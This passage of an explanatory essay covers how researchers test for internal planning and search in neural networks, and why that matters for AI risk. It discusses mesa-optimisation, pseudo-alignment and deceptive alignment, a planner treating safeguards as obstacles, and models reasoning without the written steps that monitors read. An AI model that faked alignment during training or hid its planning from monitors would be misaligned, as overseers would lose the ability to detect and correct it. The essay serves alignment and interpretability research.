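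This matters for HRM because Ren and Liu sorted its runs into four kinds by looking at PCA plots. The runs are much shorter than the random walks, so the formula does not refute their classification, and the sudden drops in error, which do not depend on the plots, support part of it. But they examined only the plane of the plot when they found that the false point was a minimum of rule conflicts, and a point can be a minimum on a plane even if conflicts fall in another direction. Measuring distances in the full latent space, and plotting random walks of the same length for comparison, would show how much of the pattern comes from the projection.

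### Networks with a known algorithm

Researchers can check their methods on networks whose algorithm they already know. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, wrote six algorithms that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list and two look for duplicates by counting. They built each algorithm into a transformer and made 100 variants of it with different architectures and weights. All the variants reached at least 96% accuracy, so researchers could not identify the algorithm from accuracy alone.

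One method tests whether two networks share an algorithm without describing it. It compares the first network's activations with those of one of its own variants and with those of the second network. The score ranges from 0, if the variant is always closer, to 1, if the variant is closer only half the time. Networks with the same algorithm scored high. Pairs of different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43, while pairs of sorting and counting algorithms averaged 0.01.

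A similar set of controls for planning could include three networks that are equally accurate on the same mazes: one that traces routes, one that settles without comparing routes, and one that follows stored rules. Researchers could run every test on these networks without knowing which was which, then compare them with a trained planner. Making variants of the trained planner is difficult because it requires knowing which of its components do not matter. The score can also be hard to interpret. Sun and Toneva found that it mostly separated two families of language models known to use different mechanisms, but they could not explain why some pairs from different families scored higher than expected.

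Hand-written weights may also be tidier than those that training produces. *Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks* (2026) offers a compromise, which is to start from weights that implement a known algorithm and then limit training so that the network stays related to that algorithm. Its case study is about textures, but the same approach could produce a partly trained network that still searches in a known way.

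*CircuitKIT* (2026) shows why such checks are worthwhile. It tests six methods for finding the components that GPT-2 Small, an early language model, uses to complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to". Earlier research had identified the attention heads involved. One family of methods mostly picked these heads. Of the 15 components another method picked, 12 were not attention heads and the other three were the wrong heads. Without the earlier research, it would have been hard to tell which method to trust.

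The nearest example for planning itself is the work of Jensen and colleagues, who stimulated both a designed planner and a trained one. Only the trained network returned to the better route, and they could interpret this difference because they knew how the designed network worked.

### Looking for plans without knowing their form

Most of these tests require researchers to guess what a plan looks like inside the network. They could instead assume that the network represents imagined situations the same way it represents its input. A decoder trained to reconstruct the current board from early activations might then reconstruct future boards from later activations.

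This method worked for a small recurrent network that learned to count the living cells after two to four steps of the Game of Life, in which simple rules determine which cells on a grid live or die. The decoder learned to reconstruct the starting board and to produce realistic-looking boards, but never received the later boards. Its reconstructions had average correlations of 0.73 to 0.93 with the true boards across set-ups. On an AlphaZero-type chess network, the same method often produced the current board with pieces added or removed, seemingly at random, and only occasionally showed a valid queen move.

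The chess result is weak evidence against planning, because a network could plan using ideas like "attack the kingside" that do not correspond to a complete board position. The Game of Life result is not evidence of search, since the game involves no choices and the network only has to simulate one future.

*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* lets a language model finish its text, then looks for earlier signs of the words it wrote. The paper also suggests a version that would not need the finished text. At each step, researchers would look for internal features that promote words absent from the input and treat those words as possible plans. In the couplet about the carrot, this could reveal both "rabbit" and "habit" before the model wrote either. It would probably also flag many words that are merely related to the topic, so researchers would still have to test which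 ones affect the text.

NicholasKees and janus recommend methods that record many things at once, since yes-or-no experiments are of little use to researchers who do not yet know what to ask. AI agents could help by trying many concepts, as they did in Du and Chung's Sokoban experiment. But other AI systems given the same question recovered only 6% to 19% of the known findings. Judging from their research records, unsuitable concepts chosen early on seem to have hindered their attempts to study how the plans form and to alter them.

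## Why the distinction matters for risk

Concern about internal search goes back to *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* by Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019). They argued that training could produce a network that competently pursues a goal nobody gave it. Some steps of their argument depend on search, while others apply equally well to a network that settles into an attractor or follows stored heuristics.

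### The 2019 argument

The argument starts by defining an optimiser strictly, as a system that searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score highly on an objective it represents explicitly. Whether a system is an optimiser therefore depends on the algorithm it runs, not just on its results. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimiser, because the person who designed it did the optimising. Training is an optimiser, because it searches for weights that improve a score, called the base objective. If the trained network is also an optimiser, it is called a mesa-optimiser, and the score it uses internally is its mesa-objective.

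Hubinger and colleagues give two main reasons why training might produce a mesa-optimiser. The first is variety. In their simplified model, the optimisation that goes into each situation is

(P − f(x))/N + x

Optimisation is measured in bits, where one bit halves the number of remaining options. P is the total optimisation that training can provide, and N is the number of situations, each of which needs a different policy. The network contributes x bits in each situation, and training uses f(x) bits to build a network that can do this. Training has to divide the remaining P − f(x) bits among all N situations, while the network can apply all x bits to the situation it is in.

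Suppose P is 10,000 bits and each bit of x takes 100 bits of training. With 10 situations, a network that does no optimising has 1,000 bits of tuning for each, and adding search would make it worse. With 1,000 situations, the same network has 10 bits for each, while one that relies entirely on search has 100.

The second reason is compression. A short search program can replace a long list of memorised answers, so training that favours simple solutions might produce a general maze solver even if the network sees only one very long maze.

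Hubinger and colleagues expect limits on running time to favour stored heuristics over search. Training also improves a network in small steps, so it may never reach a search procedure if a partial one doesn't improve performance. A memory that persists between steps should make search easier to learn, so recurrent networks would be more likely than fixed-depth networks to become mesa-optimisers.

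Later experiments give these ideas some support. Jensen and colleagues' networks reliably learned to represent future moves only when the rewards varied enough. Hubinger and colleagues also thought that a network trained by ordinary reinforcement learning to play chess well would plausibly need something like an internal tree search. Researchers have so far demonstrated only look-ahead in the chess network Leela, although Leela is an imperfect test of this idea because it learned by imitating a tree search.

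Nobody chooses the mesa-objective the way programmers choose the base objective. Suppose an agent earns a reward for reaching a door, and every door in its training mazes is red. Reaching a door and reaching something red then earn the same reward, so training cannot distinguish between the two goals. In a new maze with blue doors and other red objects, the agent may head for the red objects. Hubinger and colleagues call such an agent pseudo-aligned.

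The danger comes from combining a wrong goal with competence. If the agent's abilities also failed in the new maze, it would just get lost, but a mesa-optimiser could work out a route to a red object through corridors it had never seen. In deceptive alignment, the most worrying case, a mesa-optimiser with a different objective behaves as intended during training because doing so serves that objective. Hubinger and colleagues wrote that the systems of 2019 did not produce dangerous mesa-optimisers, and that they did not know whether later systems would.

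### Which steps need search?

A stored heuristic such as "move toward anything red" could make a network confuse doors with red things, even without search. The maze agent that Mini and colleagues studied sometimes went to the corner where the cheese had always been, and nobody knows whether it searches for its routes.

A network needs more than a simple rule to pursue the wrong goal in unfamiliar places, because a rule like "move toward anything red" fails when the route requires a detour. Search would be enough. Settling into an attractor would also be enough if the input includes the walls and the attractors encode good routes to red objects. A network that settles this way might count as searching under the broad definition but not as an optimiser under the 2019 definition, because it might not represent its objective explicitly.

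Deceptive alignment is the most demanding step because the network needs an objective that extends beyond its current task, some knowledge of how training works, and a way to use that knowledge to protect the objective. Planning would help, but Demski argues in *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles* that explicit search isn't necessary. A network could store what it knows about its goal separately from what it knows about the world, and combine the two by some method more direct than search.

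Hubinger and colleagues are ultimately concerned with optimisation toward a coherent but unsafe objective. They assume that a system that searches will have a coherent objective, but acknowledge in a footnote that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for having one.

### Objections to the definition

One objection is that the definition is too hard to apply. *Clarifying mesa-optimization* points out that an attention head scans many inputs and weights some more heavily, which could technically count as search. According to the essay, real networks are likely to mix stored heuristics with fragments of search, like a chess grandmaster who has one second to choose a move and relies on instincts built up over years of working through variations. If so, mesa-optimisation will increase gradually from one model to the next, and researchers should not expect a clear warning sign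 when it appears. The essay treats whether a model "truly" searches as less important than whether it can make long-term plans that could lead to a catastrophe.

They also predict that networks trained on mazes, chess or small optimisation problems will not apply one procedure over and over, as a conventional program would. Leela fits this fairly well, because it combines look-ahead with preferences for captures and safe moves. Brinkmann and colleagues' path-finding transformer does not, because on short paths it takes the same backward step in layer after layer. Nor does the Sokoban player, which applies the same kernels at every square and every tick. However, they say in the essay that their arguments would need rethinking for networks with more recurrence. One commenter had objected that a network can do many things at once in each layer, so it could repeat a useful procedure throughout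 its depth and still do other work.

Demski objects that the definition is too narrow. *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles* distinguishes mesa-search from mesa-control. A mesa-searcher runs an internal search, while a mesa-controller steers effectively toward an objective by any method, such as search, a thermostat-like rule or memorised strategies. Demski argues that if a searcher and a controller are equally effective, they are equally concerning, because they have the same consequences.

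Demski also sees no obvious place to draw a line between them. A brute-force search tries every option, and a heuristic search skips unpromising ones. Binary search still moves through possibilities, but it uses their order to eliminate half of them at a time. Calculus can find the best answer directly, without trying any others. A lookup table, at the far end of the range, does almost no computation.

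The researcher Richard Ngo pointed out that mesa-control seems to include any highly competent policy. Demski responded by excluding completely short-sighted systems, such as a program that answers each question well without steering anything beyond that answer.

An alternative criterion is whether a system represents its objective explicitly. If a network has learned one harmful habit, there is little reason to expect it to learn a second that serves the same end, but if it stores a wrong objective and uses it for every decision, its errors will all serve that objective. Demski thinks a successful theory might be built on this criterion, but still wants to prevent misaligned mesa-control in general.

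Demski is right that two equally effective systems are equally dangerous, but researchers can't observe in advance how effective a network will be in new situations. Knowing its mechanism can help them predict this. The mechanism also affects what they can inspect. *Selection vs Control* notes that a controller doesn't have to represent its objective explicitly, so researchers may have to infer the objective from behaviour.

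### Wrong goals and false attractors

Suppose three agents enter a maze with a blue exit door and a red box reachable only by a detour. All three should go to the door.

The first agent searches for routes to red things. It finds the detour, and if someone blocks that route, it looks for another.

The second agent settles into attractors that encode good routes to red things, and it also reaches the box. If something disturbs its state along the way, it may recover, as Jensen and colleagues' trained planner did after they stimulated a poorer route. The agent would be an optimiser under Flint's definition even if researchers could find no explicit objective in its activations.

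The third agent also settles, and it learned the right goal in training. In this maze, however, its state settles into a false attractor that decodes to a dead end, so the agent reaches neither the box nor the door.

| | Searches for the wrong goal | Settles on routes to the wrong goal | Caught in a false attractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer runs | May find better routes to the wrong goal | Help until the state settles | Do not help |
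| Random restarts | Same wrong goal | Same wrong goal, perhaps by another route | May lead to the correct answer |
| Errors in different mazes | Lead to the same kind of object | Lead to the same kind of object | Need have nothing in common |

*Predictions from the definitions, not experimental results.*

The first two agents pose much the same risk, although one searches and the other may not. Repeated attempts also affect them differently from the third agent. Voting over relabelled puzzles raised HRM's accuracy on Sudoku, but it would not correct a wrong goal, because most runs would choose the red box.

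A false attractor could still cause serious harm in a network that controls machinery, where one mistake may be enough. But the harm would be accidental, and there is no reason to expect the network to work around people's attempts to prevent it. A planner with a wrong goal might work around a new safeguard, because it would treat it like any other obstacle to that goal.

Finding a network's search and its objective would not be enough to predict its behavior, because other parts of the network may override the search's result. In the chess network Leela, for example, late layers override some correct solutions.

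### Replacing the target of a search

If a network does search, researchers might be able to correct its goal directly. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, proposes this in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, under the slogan "Just Retarget the Search". The proposal has three steps:

1. Find the network's internal concept of what it should aim for, such as the user's intention.
2. Find its internal search process.
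3. Make that concept the target of the search.

This would remove any mismatch between the training objective and the network's own objective, because researchers would set the network's objective themselves. They would still have to choose a good target. Wentworth also expects they would have to repeat the procedure during training, while the search is only partly formed, to keep a misaligned system from emerging first. He does not consider the method robust enough to try on a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong target could be disastrous.

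The proposal requires the network to already contain a suitable concept and to have a search that works with many different targets. NicholasKees and janus compare this kind of search to well-organised computer code, in which each function exchanges only a few variables with the rest, so a programmer can change one without breaking the others. They add that nobody knows what form the target would take in a learned search. In A\*, the target is a location, and in Monte Carlo tree search, it is a function that evaluates positions.

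In a reply to Wentworth, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah doubted that the networks we care about will search in this way, because heuristics take so much less computation. A network limited to 10¹⁵ operations can't compare 10¹⁰⁰ plans. If it compares only ten, most of the computation goes into producing those ten, and changing the goal might not change how it produces them. A\* has a similar problem because it relies on an estimate of how far each option is from the goal, and that estimate could be useless for a new goal.

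Wentworth answered that general methods can produce these estimates for any goal. In a maze, for instance, a search can ignore the walls and use the straight-line distance to whichever square is the target. Wentworth also expected a general search to break problems into parts and run itself on each, so researchers would replace only the target of the outermost search. Shah accepted that a network could have this structure, but expected learned systems to depend mostly on knowledge specific to their training.

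Another commenter gave the example of the chess engine Stockfish. If its goal were to have as many pawns as possible rather than to win, its methods for judging who is winning and its tables of solved endgames would no longer help. Someone replied that the systems that pose the greatest risk will be general enough to handle many tasks, unlike specialised systems such as Stockfish.

The networks in earlier sections suggest that this proposal depends most on whether the target is separate from the rest of the computation. Researchers redirected the maze agent by editing its goal, without knowing whether it searches. The spacetime attractor plans by settling and receives the reward as an input, so a new reward leads to a new plan. Hopfield and Tank's network also settles, but the distances between cities are built into its weights. Making it find the cheapest tour instead of the shortest would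 require changing all the weights that encode distance.

The Sokoban player seems to be somewhere in between. Researchers might be able to make it push boxes to other squares by editing the channels that mark targets. A different kind of goal, such as keeping the boxes apart, would probably require changing the weights that start, extend and stop its routes.

### Is the Sokoban player a mesa-optimiser?

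In *Understanding Planning in Neural Networks*, Garriga-Alonso (2023) presented the Sokoban research, then at an early stage, as an empirical test for mesa-optimisers. The motive was concern about AI systems that plan for long-term goals nobody understands, because seizing resources would help with many such goals. Garriga-Alonso expected the network to contain candidate plans and evaluations of them.

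Taufeeque and colleagues later concluded from the Sokoban-playing network that agentic mesa-optimisers exist. Other researchers had argued that transformers internally fit linear models to the examples in their input, but Taufeeque and colleagues do not count this as agentic. They also report that the Sokoban network's learned values differ harmlessly from its reward, in that activity in the path channels leaves out the penalty for moving.

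The network meets part of the 2019 definition of a mesa-optimiser, because it represents alternative routes and selects among them. Whether it explicitly represents an objective is less clear, because the activity that decides between routes is only a crude proxy for the reward. Someone who insists on an explicit objective could reasonably call the network a planner but not a mesa-optimiser.

The claim that the network's values differ from its reward also depends on how we describe the network. An objective defined only by the activity in the path channels leaves out the penalty for moving. But if the objective includes everything that influences the choice, such as which route connects first, the network does have a rough preference for using fewer moves.

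In either case, we can infer little about danger from the difference. It affects how quickly the player finishes a level, but the player still plans to put boxes on targets. Taufeeque and colleagues did not run an equivalent of the test with blue doors, in which the intended goal and a plausible substitute would lead to different behaviour. On oversized boards, the network fails because it plans poorly, not because it competently pursues something else. The study is therefore good evidence that ordinary training can produce internal planning, but hardly any evidence on whether such planners acquire harmful goals.

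### Reasoning that models do not write down

Many language models write out their reasoning (a chain of thought) before they answer. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) describes this as a useful but possibly fragile opportunity for safety, because people or other AI systems can check the text for signs that a model intends to misbehave. A search inside the network leaves no such text to check.

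Newer models can do more without writing anything down. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests leading models before their release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

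One AISI test measures how hard a mathematics problem a model can solve without written working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). The limit for models AISI had tested before was about 6 minutes.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Wang and colleagues, found that models reason better without written steps when the underlying model is better at predicting text, and that some architectural changes also help. Wang and colleagues expect written reasoning to become less useful for monitoring as models grow more intelligent.

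Architecture may also matter because a leading model may be a looped transformer. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) mentions a press report that GPT-6 Astra is one. If the report is correct, researchers could ask the same questions about attractors and basins in GPT-6 Astra that they have asked about small puzzle solvers.

AISI's and OpenAI's findings show what these models can do without written steps, but not whether they do it by searching internally. A model might solve a problem that takes a student 40 minutes by comparing several approaches, by applying many stored rules in sequence, or by recalling a theorem that makes the problem short. The student's time also measures difficulty for people, which need not correspond to the number of alternatives a network considers. But if a model forms a plan without writing it down, a monitor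 that reads only its text cannot catch the plan before the model acts. Researchers would have to look for the plan in the activations, using methods they have tested mostly on much smaller networks.
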